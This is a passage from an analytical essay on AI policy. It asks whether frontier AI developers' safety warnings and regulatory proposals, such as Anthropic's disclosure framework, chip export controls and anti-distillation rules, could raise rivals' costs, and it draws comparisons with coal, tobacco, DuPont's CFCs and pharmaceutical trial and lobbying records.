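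Few outsiders could check everything even if developers published it. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons takes specialists, and METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1. Most readers will always have to rely on someone else to check the evidence, so they also need to consider the checker's interests and competence. METR said it could not disclose one source of information it used to assess Mythos 5.1, so readers have to take its word for that part, although METR does not sell the model.

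Giving no weight to uncheckable evidence would therefore be a mistake. Officials would have to ignore a warning about a new weapons capability if the details were too dangerous to release. In the numerical example, a "low risk" report is some evidence even when the developer is certain to shade its reports, because it still lowers the estimate from 20% to 15.6%. Counting only checkable evidence could also encourage developers to publish whatever results are easiest to repeat. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses the worry about "safetywashing", in which companies report formal measures that do little to improve safety.

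Confidential access is a partial answer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require developers to send officials quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which describes these requirements, suggests that developers could publish versions without the sensitive parts. A written record also makes it easier to hold a company to account if its claims turn out to be false.

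Reviewers can also tell the public whether anything important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removal and whether the findings depended on what was removed. Such statements partly restore Milgrom's condition, because readers learn that evidence exists even though they can't see it.

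If a developer secretly vetoed its worst reviews, the public would see only the better ones. Anthropic had the right to stop publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but let it appear without redactions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists several ways to report on reviews done inside a company, and one of the least demanding is to announce that a review took place. Even that would help, because people who know about a review can ask why its findings never appeared.

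## Whether the proposed rules would cost competitors more than their sponsor

Outsiders can estimate whether a lab would make money from a rule it supports, though they can't test its motives directly. If Anthropic would lose money under a law it asked for, there is less reason to think it exaggerates danger to burden competitors. If it would profit, readers need more support for its warnings from people who wouldn't profit from the law.

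### When a rule is profitable

Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for a strategy in which a company makes its competitors' production more expensive. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors leave the market and then tries to recover its losses. A company that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first or drive anyone out. The competitors cut their output, the price rises and the company can profit immediately.

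In the model, one large company faces many small ones that cannot influence the price. Suppose the large company sells x units at price p and average cost c, so that it earns (p − c)x. A rule then raises the price by Δp and the company's average cost by Δc. If the company keeps selling x units, its profit changes by

(Δp − Δc)x

A company gains if a rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's average cost at its original output. A rule can occasionally be profitable even when this condition fails, because the company can change how much it sells.

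A company that makes 100 units for $6 each and sells them for $10 each earns $400. If a rule raises the price to $11 and the unit cost to $6.40, and the company still sells 100 units, it earns $460 and has a good reason to lobby for the rule, even though it must obey it. If the unit cost rises to $7.50, the company earns only $350 and would normally oppose the rule.

How far the price rises depends on what the rule adds to the competitors' marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. If the large company keeps its output fixed,

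Δp = m × (1 − s)k / ((1 − s)k + d)

Here m is the increase in the competitors' marginal cost and s is the large company's market share. When the price rises by 1%, competitors increase output by k% and customers buy d% less. If s is one half, k is 2 and d is 1, the price rises by half of the competitors' extra cost, so a rule that costs them $2 a unit produces the $1 rise in the example. If customers are more sensitive to price and d is 4, the price rises by only 40 cents, and a company whose own unit cost also rose by 40 cents gains nothing.

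Competitors do not always lose from a rule that raises their costs. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, found that prices can rise by more than enough to cover those costs. The rule then works rather like a cartel, and customers pay for it. OpenAI's support for the RAISE Act is therefore compatible with both OpenAI and Anthropic profiting from the act, but only if it raises prices.

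### Fixed costs and companies that already comply

*Raising rivals fixed costs* notes that the original theory concerned costs that vary with output. The cost of a safety report is mostly fixed, since writing it takes about as much work whether the model answers a million questions or a billion. The report doesn't add to the cost of producing another answer, so competitors who stay in the market have little reason to charge more. A fixed cost raises prices mainly by making some companies leave or discouraging others from entering.

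The burden on competitors depends heavily on their size. If complying with a law cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of its sales on compliance, which could be much of its profit. Anthropic, at its recent rate of sales, would spend about 0.03%. Unless the law exempts smaller developers, a cost that is negligible for Anthropic could deter a smaller company from entering the market.

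A company that already does what the rule requires has a further advantage, because its costs barely rise (Δc is close to zero) and almost any rise in price is profit. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a mandatory product standard may exclude competitors while costing its sponsor almost nothing.

A lab may also want such a rule for a more innocent reason. As with a joint slowdown, a careful lab loses less ground when its competitors must run the same tests. The lab may profit, but the public also gets tests that competition would otherwise discourage.

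### Coal, tobacco and the ozone layer

An early application of the idea came from American coal mining. In *Pennington v. United Mine Workers of America*, small mine operators alleged that the largest coal companies had agreed not to resist the union's wage demands as long as they could match the increases with higher productivity. In return, the union would refuse special terms to small operators in Kentucky and Tennessee. According to the US Supreme Court's summary of the case, the alleged plan also included getting the Secretary of Labor to set a higher minimum wage than in other industries, under a law on government purchasing.

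In a 1968 article, the economist Oliver Williamson explained why large mines might welcome higher wages. Small mines used more workers and fewer machines, so an industry-wide wage raised their costs more. His analysis shows that the alleged plan to impose such a wage could have been profitable, but not that the companies carried it out. The conspiracy was still only an allegation when the US District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee set out the claims for a retrial in *Lewis v. Pennington* (1966).

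Bartel and Thomas (1987) looked for similar effects in wages and profits under American workplace safety and environmental rules in *Predation through Regulation*. They separated the direct cost of compliance from the indirect gain a company makes when the rules cost its competitors more, and found evidence that some companies and their workers gained overall. This is stronger evidence that uneven rules benefit some companies than that those companies had asked for the rules.

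In February 2000, the cigarette maker Philip Morris decided to seek regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, whose earlier attempt to regulate tobacco it had fought all the way to the Supreme Court. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) describes how the company helped write legislation and lobbied for it. The company criticised two early bills in public while gathering support for them in private, so that it would not seem to be dictating terms to Congress.

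Congress passed the tobacco law in June 2009. Philip Morris, which had about half the American market, strongly supported the bill, while the other major cigarette companies opposed it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) reports that these competitors feared tight limits on marketing would strengthen the leader's position, since lesser-known brands need advertising more than Marlboro does. The law also required FDA approval for new products unless they were substantially equivalent to existing ones, but it exempted products already on sale by 15 February 2007.

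*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argued that even a perfect public health law would have benefited Philip Morris, because it would tend to preserve the existing market. According to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*, R.J. Reynolds and several other companies soon challenged the marketing limits in the law that passed, and Philip Morris did not join them in court. Their challenge is good evidence that they expected to lose from the law, but it doesn't measure what anyone gained. Leading public health groups also supported the law, at a time when tobacco was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year.

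The chemical company DuPont is a clearer case of a business that profited from a true warning. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont spent the next decade arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify restrictions. In 1986 it came out in favor of international limits, and it then supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required producers to halve their output by 2000.

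Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace the change partly to DuPont's commercial interests. CFCs were no longer very profitable. DuPont had identified substitutes and expected them to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs. Few companies had the skill and capital to make the new chemicals, and small producers, especially in developing countries, stood to lose their business. Customers were also unlikely to buy much less at the higher price (a low d in Salop and Scheffman's terms), because the chemicals were only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

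The danger was real even though DuPont had an interest in the rules. Soon after governments signed the protocol, measurements from aircraft over Antarctica linked chlorine compounds to the loss of ozone. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere too, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In a teaching case, INSEAD (2026) credits this decision with contributing to the recovery of the ozone layer that scientists documented 30 years later.

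DuPont stressed the uncertainty of the science when restrictions threatened its product, and the risk of delay once it had substitutes to sell. An official who relied on DuPont alone would have been misled in the first period and right in the second, and could not have told which was which. The most important evidence came from scientists outside the company, such as the British researchers who found the ozone hole.

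DuPont's plan also went less well than the company had hoped. Congress imposed a windfall profits tax on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, while electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards. A company that supports a rule for profit can therefore overestimate that profit. Legislators can also keep a useful rule and tax away part of its sponsor's gains.

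### Which developers the AI proposals cover

The tobacco law gave existing products an advantage over new ones. Most proposals for frontier AI instead exempt small developers by setting thresholds for company size and the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The table compares two laws with two of Anthropic's proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Training operations | Size of developer |
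| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | No minimum |
| California's SB 53, main duties | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | A threshold, but no figure | About $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research spending |

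Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) offered the $100 million figure as an example and asked start-ups what the threshold should be. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a modest research budget would probably have been covered by that proposal, but it falls outside the framework that Anthropic (2026) published eleven months later. A company that mainly wanted to hold back smaller competitors would have had little reason to raise the limit, because doing so made the proposal less useful for that purpose.

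The framework is also broader than SB 53 because it would cover a new company with little revenue but a $2 billion research budget, which could be exempt from SB 53's main duties. Such a company might be a serious competitor to Anthropic, but it might also build a dangerous model before it had many customers. The research spending test therefore has a safety purpose as well as a possible commercial one.

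The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* predicted that Anthropic's framework would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the sponsor profits because the rule raises the costs of many small competitors. Anthropic's framework would exempt small competitors and raise costs for a few large companies, including Anthropic. If exempt developers can offer a good enough substitute, the large companies can't easily pass those costs on to customers.

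But the thresholds could change. Anthropic wants a government agency to review them at least once a year, and suggests that it may eventually make more sense to base them on what models can do than on the number of computing operations used in training. The rules might then cover developers who train powerful models cheaply. The procedure for changing the thresholds could therefore matter to a smaller company as much as the current thresholds.

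### What each duty would do to costs and prices

The framework would require disclosures including a published safety framework, a system card for each major model, a risk report at least every six months and a yearly certificate of compliance. The costs are largely fixed and would fall on companies with at least hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or a billion dollars to spend on research. They are unlikely to drive such companies out of the market, so Δp should be close to zero. Anthropic already publishes most of these documents, so its Δc should also be small.

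Anthropic's main competitors also do much of what a disclosure law would require, so such a law would probably give Anthropic little advantage over them. It would, however, stop any of them from withdrawing their disclosures later, as Anthropic argued in 2025. The law might burden xAI or Meta more if they have more work left to do, but even then it would barely affect their prices.

The burden of independent evaluation could fall more unevenly. Within six months of enactment, each covered developer would have to start working with an outside evaluator and give it access to the company's most capable models and unredacted reports. Few evaluators are qualified, and Anthropic has already worked with one, METR. Developers without such experience might have to wait or pay more. Anthropic has suggested public money, a common industry fund and random assignment of evaluators, which would reduce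 this advantage. It did not say how companies would split the cost of a common fund, and equal shares would burden the smallest companies most.

The security requirements may cost Anthropic more than Google, relative to its size. The framework would require a programme that protects the whole development process from outside attackers and the company's own staff, and that regularly tests those protections by attempting to break in. Google can spread much of that expense over a far larger business. However, the penalties for the same violation would be larger for Google, because they would scale with a developer's global revenue, which in Google's case includes advertising income.

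The power to block a model matters much more than the cost of paperwork. If new duties delayed a well-prepared lab's next model by two weeks and a competitor's by six, the prepared lab would gain four weeks in which customers might switch to it. That could easily be worth more than $20 million. But an agency might use its power first on the most capable model on the market, which could be Anthropic's. The export-control order of June 2026 left Anthropic's competitors free to keep selling their models.

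The framework differs most from what Philip Morris wanted on liability. One of the tobacco company's conditions was a federal limit on damages claims under state law, and Barker reports that its chief lobbyist promised to do everything possible to kill any bill without one. Anthropic proposed that federal law should leave state claims alone, and that compliance should not protect a developer from liability. Anthropic's later draft bill proposed broader preemption, so the framework is better evidence of what the company said it would accept than of what it would insist on in negotiations.

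Apart from the power to block models, these duties would probably do little to help Anthropic profit from higher prices. The company could still gain from a better reputation or from avoiding stricter laws, but neither depends on burdening its competitors. The accusation that Anthropic invents danger to profit from disclosure rules is therefore weaker than the general theory suggests.

### Open-weight models and growing companies

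Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what closed labs can charge. If a rule removed good free models from the market, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could raise their prices, while their own costs might hardly change. Of the possible effects of safety rules, this one comes closest to the profitable case in the example.

Some of the framework's rules would be harder for developers of open-weight models to satisfy, although none is specific to those models. An agency could act if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the developer's safeguards. Users can often remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so an open model might fail where an equally capable closed one passed. The agency could also ask for limits on access to a model already in use, which is impractical once thousands of people have copies.

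Those distinctions reflect a real difference in control and would matter even if Anthropic had no products to sell. But Anthropic has a strong commercial interest here, so its claims about the danger of open models need more outside support than its claims in favour of disclosure. A useful check would be to run the same dangerous-capability test on open and closed models, with someone other than a closed lab choosing the test.

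The effect on prices would also depend on foreign developers. A Chinese company that publishes a model for free may earn and spend too little to meet the framework's thresholds, and American officials might struggle to penalise it even if it met them. American start-ups could keep building products with its models. A domestic rule might therefore burden Meta without giving closed labs much more power over prices.

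For a growing developer, the problem is crossing the threshold. Suppose it has just under $500 million in revenue, a research budget below the limit and a 10% profit margin, so it earns about $50 million a year. If crossing the threshold costs it $20 million a year, its profit falls to $30 million and does not return to $50 million until revenue reaches $700 million. A company that doubles its sales every year would reach that level in about six months, but one growing by 10% a year would need about three and a half years. The slower company might prefer to stay below the threshold or sell itself to a larger one. Duties that increased gradually with size would largely remove the problem.

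A start-up that stays below the threshold may gain customers if the rules make large labs slower or more expensive. Its investors might still oppose a law like SB 53 because they expect legislators to lower the thresholds later, or because they also own shares in the large labs. Investors who hope to sell the start-up to one of those labs would also lose out if compliance costs reduced what the lab could pay.

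### Rules that fall mainly on foreign competitors

The chip export controls that Anthropic supports work very differently from disclosure rules. Training and running models takes large numbers of advanced chips. If Chinese developers cannot buy the best ones, they must pay more, use less efficient hardware or train smaller models. Their costs grow with the amount of computing they do, and costs of this kind raise prices in Salop and Scheffman's model.

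The controls would hardly raise Anthropic's costs and might lower them, because fewer buyers would be competing for a limited supply of chips. If Anthropic's costs don't rise (Δc ≤ 0), it gains if the controls raise the price of competing models at all.

The gain might still be small. Anthropic's largest competitors are American and would benefit in the same way, so competition from them would continue to limit its prices. Chinese developers could also find other suppliers or learn to do more with fewer chips. The gain also does not make the security argument for controls false, as DuPont's history shows. But Anthropic gives up little by supporting export controls, so its support is poor evidence of sincerity, and officials need other reasons to believe that the controls improve security.

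Rules against distillation raise a similar question. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Labs call large-scale distillation without permission an attack. Anthropic's framework would require covered developers to monitor for such attacks and create channels for reporting them to the government and to one another. It also proposes legal protection for companies that share their defences.

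Monitoring costs money, but a lab has a commercial reason to do it even without the rule, because a cheap copy of its model takes away customers. The rule therefore adds little to Anthropic's costs while making imitation more expensive for domestic and foreign competitors. Sharing information could also make defence cheaper for every large lab, but smaller developers below the threshold would not automatically receive it.

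Rules against distillation also have a plausible safety case, since someone who copies a model's dangerous abilities may leave out its safeguards. Outsiders can test part of that claim by comparing how often the original and the suspected copy help with the same dangerous requests. Confirming that the copying took place is harder, because the evidence is usually in the lab's own records of who used its model and how. If a lab accuses a foreign competitor of distillation and asks for rules to stop it, officials have good reason to have someone independent examine those records before acting.

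## What drug companies' trials and lobbying show

Drug companies have for decades tested the products they sell, and they have often asked governments to restrict competitors' products on safety grounds. Their record is unusually easy to check because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, holds trial results that companies never published and has ruled on many of their warnings about competitors.

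### How far sponsored results favour the sponsor

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of comparisons between industry-funded trials and other trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 of them in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines medical evidence.

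A company that wants approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its main trials. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on antidepressants with the journal articles that doctors read. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for newer antidepressants. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, by the economist Tamar Oostrom (2024), compared trials of the same drugs with and without the maker's sponsorship.

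| Study | Sample | Comparison | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lundh and colleagues, 2017 | 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials | Industry-funded trials and others | Sponsored trials had favourable results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often |
| Turner and colleagues, 2008 | 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients | Journal articles and FDA files | Average effect of 0.41 in journals and 0.31 in the files |
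| Turner and colleagues, 2022 | 30 trials of 4 newer antidepressants, with 13,747 patients | Journal articles and FDA files | Average effect of 0.29 in journals and 0.24 in the files |
| Oostrom, 2024 | 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics | The same drugs with and without the maker's sponsorship | Sponsored drugs appeared 49% more effective relative to the alternatives |

Turner measured the drugs' advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely patients' results vary. By this measure, journals overstated the benefit of the older drugs by about a third and the newer ones by about a fifth.

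If half of independent trials favoured a drug, Lundh's 27% would mean that about 64% of sponsored trials did. This difference doesn't prove that funding changed the results, because companies may put their money into better drugs. The review is less clear about harm, which is closer to the subject of a lab's safety claims. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an earlier Cochrane review that found sponsored studies less likely to report harms. Lundh and colleagues could not confirm this. They estimated that sponsored trials had favourable results on harm 1.37 times as often as independent trials, but the plausible range ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

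Turner's 2008 study compared the FDA's and the journals' accounts of the same trials, so better drugs can't explain the difference between them. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials favourable, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look favourable. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when only about half had. The drugs still did better than a placebo in the FDA's files, so a doctor who responded to the bias by assuming they did nothing would also have been wrong.

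The bias varied widely between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that, in the older group, switching from the journals to the FDA's data reduced a drug's apparent effect by between 10% and 41%. Two of the four newer drugs showed practically no difference between the journals and the FDA's data. Most of the unpublished trials concerned a third, vilazodone, whose effect was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had most clearly approved, the overall difference for the newer drugs disappeared. An industry average is therefore a poor guide to how much one company has slanted its results.

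Oostrom's study comes closest to isolating the effect of the sponsor. For example, the drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Oostrom made the same kind of comparison across many pairs of drugs. The effect was only slightly smaller in trials run after approval, so early luck with a new drug does not explain most of it.

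The effect was largest where two companies had opposing interests. Oostrom found that the maker's involvement raised a drug's apparent advantage by 39% when she compared industry trials with trials that had no industry sponsor, and by 83% when she compared industry trials with one another. A lab's comparisons between its own models and a competitor's also put two commercial interests in conflict, which is a reason to be especially careful with them.

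Independent partners may reduce the bias towards sponsors, but the evidence is weak. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies may have funded trials alone when they were more confident of success. The study also covered only heavily cited trials, which are likely to be those with striking results.

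### How accurate data can give a misleading answer

A drug company can mislead readers without inventing data. If it publishes only its best trials, readers will overestimate the drug's benefit even though every published number is correct. An AI developer can mislead readers in the same way by reporting only its best test scores.

Oostrom thinks non-publication explains most of the sponsorship effect. When she added the unpublished trials she could find, the effect fell by 20%. But she had results for only 23% of a group of 163 registered trials, so many were still missing. Allowing for those reduced the effect by 50% to 90%, depending on her assumptions. These estimates are rough, but she also found that the effect shrank after 2005, when leading journals began requiring companies to register trials in advance.

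Companies can also choose which outcome to emphasise. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine failed by the measure the FDA used. The maker published them together in one article, using a different method to account for patients who dropped out. The combined result was statistically significant, and the failures of the individual trials appeared only from the fifth page of the results section onwards.

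Oostrom also found that companies tested their drugs against weaker competitors than other researchers did. Her 49% figure excludes this advantage because she compared only trials of the same drugs, so a reader who takes sponsored trials at face value may be misled by more than that.

The choice of patients can have a similar effect. In 1996 an independent review concluded that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found the herb ineffective against major depression. Critics objected that the trial's patients were too ill for even the herb's supporters to expect it to work. Both results could be right, because they concern different patients.

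Oostrom found little sign that companies generally picked favourable patients or doses. The trial design features she could measure explained only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, although her estimate was too imprecise to rule out a much larger share.

A lab has similar choices when it tests a model, and it can also compare its model with a weak version of a competitor's. The drug studies are a good reason to look for such choices, but not to treat a developer's numbers as fabricated. The studies measure the effect of commercial interest, which every drug company has, and do not separate companies that lobby from those that do not. They are therefore as much a reason to question reports from labs that oppose AI rules as reports from labs that support them.

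### Biosimilars

Many modern medicines are biologics, which manufacturers make in living cells. A biosimilar is another company's close copy of a biologic. Because living cells vary, the copy is never identical. A 2010 federal law allowed the FDA to designate some biosimilars as interchangeable with the original, so that a pharmacist could substitute one without asking the prescribing doctor.

In 2013 Amgen and Genentech, which sold some of the most profitable biologics, supported bills in several states to put conditions on biosimilar substitution. Pharmacists would have to tell the doctor about a substitution, for example, and keep records of it for several years. The companies argued that even small differences between the products could cause immune reactions, and that a doctor treating one would need to know which product the patient had received.

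No biosimilar was on sale in the United States at the time. The FDA approved the first, a copy of an Amgen drug, in 2015. In February 2013 Margaret Hamburg, then head of the FDA, said efforts to undermine trust in biosimilars were a disservice to patients. California's governor, Jerry Brown, vetoed one of the bills that October after large drug purchasers warned that it would cast doubt on the cheaper products. He signed a revised version two years later, and other states passed similar laws.

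Better evidence on safety came a decade later, in 2023, when FDA researchers combined studies of more than 5,000 patients who had switched between a biologic and its biosimilar. They found no difference in deaths, serious side effects or the number of patients who stopped treatment. The following year the agency proposed that companies should generally no longer need to run switching studies before it designated a biosimilar as interchangeable.

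The warning about substitution therefore looks exaggerated, but it was not absurd in 2013, when there was much less evidence. Recording which product a patient received is also a sensible precaution. Amgen was developing its own biosimilars, so the rules would eventually apply to some of its products too. That did not make its warning more accurate, and until then the company had far more to lose from substitution than to gain.

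### Petitions against generic drugs

Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to act on a concern about a medicine. Companies that sell brand-name drugs often use these petitions to question the safety or effectiveness of a generic (a cheaper copy) that the FDA is considering for approval. They may ask for more tests, or argue that the body would not absorb the copy in the same way as the original.

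Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, examined every petition filed against a pending generic between 2011 and 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92% of the petitions, and the FDA rejected 92%. Companies filed 39% of the petitions within six months of the expiry of a patent or other legal protection, when a generic was most likely to threaten their sales. The FDA granted only 2% of these.

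The rejection rate depends partly on how one counts mixed rulings. In response to a petition on testosterone gels, for example, the FDA refused every request that would have affected competing products but agreed to keep considering how it worded labels. Carrier and Minniti reasonably counted that as a rejection, while the FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* lists mixed rulings separately. Of the 265 petitions resolved between 2008 and September 2023, the agency denied 189, granted 10 and partly granted 58, and companies withdrew the other eight. Even if every mixed ruling counted as a success, only about a quarter of the petitions succeeded.

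A company can profit from a petition that it expects to lose. Suppose a petition costs $500,000 to prepare, and each day without a generic is worth $2 million to the brand-name company. A 30-day delay would bring it $60 million. Even with only a 5% chance of that delay, the petition would be worth $3 million on average, six times its cost. With incentives like these, a company's decision to raise a safety concern is weak evidence that the concern is justified.

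The most extreme known case involved ViroPharma, which sold a drug for a life-threatening intestinal infection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, alleged that the company had sent the FDA 24 petitions and 22 other filings without any supporting clinical data, and that the resulting delay had cost hundreds of millions of dollars (Carrier, 2018, *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*). The courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended before the FTC sued, so they never decided whether the allegations were true.

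It is hard to tell how much petitions delay approvals in general. The FDA reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, but it did not count a delay if it answered the petition within the legal deadline. Carrier points out that the agency sometimes rejected a petition and approved the generic on the same day, which could mean the approval had been waiting for the ruling.

The FDA has also had to take staff away from other work to handle the petitions. Congress requires it to answer petitions against pending generics within 150 days, and it has met most of these deadlines. The agency has complained that the law makes it put these petitions ahead of others that may raise important public health concerns. A regulator required to investigate every warning one AI lab made about another could face the same problem.

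Some self-interested petitions raised real problems, which an official who rejected every petition from a competitor would have missed. In 2011 two drug makers asked the FDA not to approve any new version of the painkiller oxycodone unless it met strict limits on certain impurities, which might damage DNA. The agency had been trying to reduce those impurities since 2002 and agreed to require either the limits or evidence that the impurities were harmless. It refused the companies' request for extra stability tests because the tests were unlikely to produce useful data.

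Companies now file far fewer of these petitions. The FDA received four in the year to September 2023, and thinks guidance it issued in 2019 may be part of the reason. The agency said it would refer a petition to the FTC if it concluded that the main purpose was delay. It made one such referral in the year to September 2022, according to its *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*.

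### Compounded drugs and the 2012 outbreak

A compounding pharmacy mixes or alters ingredients to make a medicine for a particular patient, such as one without an ingredient the patient is allergic to. The FDA does not review these medicines before patients use them. Some pharmacies also make large quantities of drugs that resemble approved products, so the makers of the approved products gain from tighter limits on compounding.

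In 2012 the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy, shipped clinics steroid injections contaminated with fungus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 infections in 20 states, many of them meningitis, and 64 deaths. The pharmacy had received an FDA warning letter about other practices in 2006 but kept operating. In 2013 Congress created a legal category for large compounders that register with the FDA and accept its inspections.

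The danger from compounding was real, even though makers of approved drugs stood to gain from warnings about it. Opponents of tighter rules had financial interests too. In 2007, a trade group for compounding pharmacists campaigned against a Senate proposal for stronger federal oversight, and Congress did not adopt it. An official who considered only the motives of the companies in favour of regulation would have overlooked both the opponents' financial interests and the contaminated vials.

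The same dispute arose again on a much larger scale over weight-loss drugs. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic and Wegovy, and Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Demand exceeded supply from 2022, and federal law lets compounders make close copies of a drug during a shortage. Many compounders then sold copies through online clinics for much less than the approved versions.

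In 2024 Eli Lilly announced that it had tested products sold as compounded tirzepatide and found bacteria, high levels of impurities and, in at least one case, nothing but sugar alcohol. That October, Novo Nordisk asked the FDA to add semaglutide to a list of drugs too difficult to compound. Both companies had a lot of money at stake, and Novo Nordisk later cut its sales forecasts, partly blaming compounded copies. Lilly's tests could show that some bad products existed, but not how common they were, because the company chose which products to test and which results to announce.

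The FDA supported part of the companies' case. In July 2024 it warned that some patients had accidentally taken five to twenty times the intended dose of compounded semaglutide, often because they had to measure it themselves with a syringe. The FDA (2026) has also raised concerns about injections that sellers shipped without proper refrigeration. It advises patients to use a compounded drug only if an approved one cannot meet their medical needs. But the agency has not shown that compounded versions harm patients more often than approved ones. The main objection it can make to all compounded versions is that nobody has reviewed their safety, effectiveness or quality.

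The decisions that helped the two companies most were about supply, not safety. The FDA declared the shortage of tirzepatide over in December 2024 and the shortage of semaglutide over in February 2025, which removed the main legal basis for copying them. The agency relied heavily on the manufacturers' own figures for production and stock. A group representing compounders sued, but the courts let the decisions stand. The manufacturers had an obvious interest in reporting plentiful supplies, though shortages at pharmacies would soon have exposed a false report.

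Sales of the copies continued. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports that in September 2026 the FDA warned a major compounding pharmacy that it had broken federal law by copying the drugs in "inordinate amounts". *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes the opposing argument that compounding lowers prices, widens access and helps patients who need an individual version. Those benefits may also be real, and those who cite them include businesses that sell the copies.

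The US health department (HHS) has been more lenient towards some other compounded drugs, announcing in October 2026 that it would not act against pharmacies that compound certain peptides, the broad class of molecules that includes semaglutide. HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) acknowledges that compounded drugs may pose risks and that the FDA does not review them, but cites strong public interest and a lack of approved alternatives. That lack of alternatives gave the government a reason to treat these peptides differently, but there was also no maker of an approved drug to oppose the policy in defence of its sales. The warnings that officials hear may therefore depend on who would profit from them, and a dangerous product with no well-funded competitor could receive too little attention.

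### Which drug companies gained from stricter testing

The most important American drug rules apply to new medicines rather than copies. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The necessary trials were expensive, and a small company had fewer products over which to spread its research costs.

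In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas used data on American and British drug companies to estimate how FDA regulation affected companies of different sizes. He found that it drastically reduced the number of new drugs the smallest American companies produced for the money they spent on research. The loss was much smaller for the largest companies, and their sales grew because they faced less competition. This fits Salop and Scheffman's model, in which a company can gain from raising its rivals' costs.

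The result shows that a safety rule with a serious public purpose can change an industry in favour of its largest companies, even if they did not design it. It does not show that large companies had asked for the law to gain that advantage, or that patients would have been better off without it. Some of the drugs that small companies stopped developing may not have worked.

FDA approval is a better guide to the effects of AI licensing, which Sam Altman proposed in 2023, than to the effects of the disclosure laws states have passed since. A small drug company had to run the same kind of trials as a large one, but California's SB 53 and Anthropic's 2026 framework exempt small developers from their main duties. Publishing a safety framework also costs far less than proving that a drug works, since the average late-stage trial costs $35 million, according to Oostrom. Thomas's findings would become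 much more relevant if legislators required every developer to prove a model safe before release.

### Why the comparison with AI is limited

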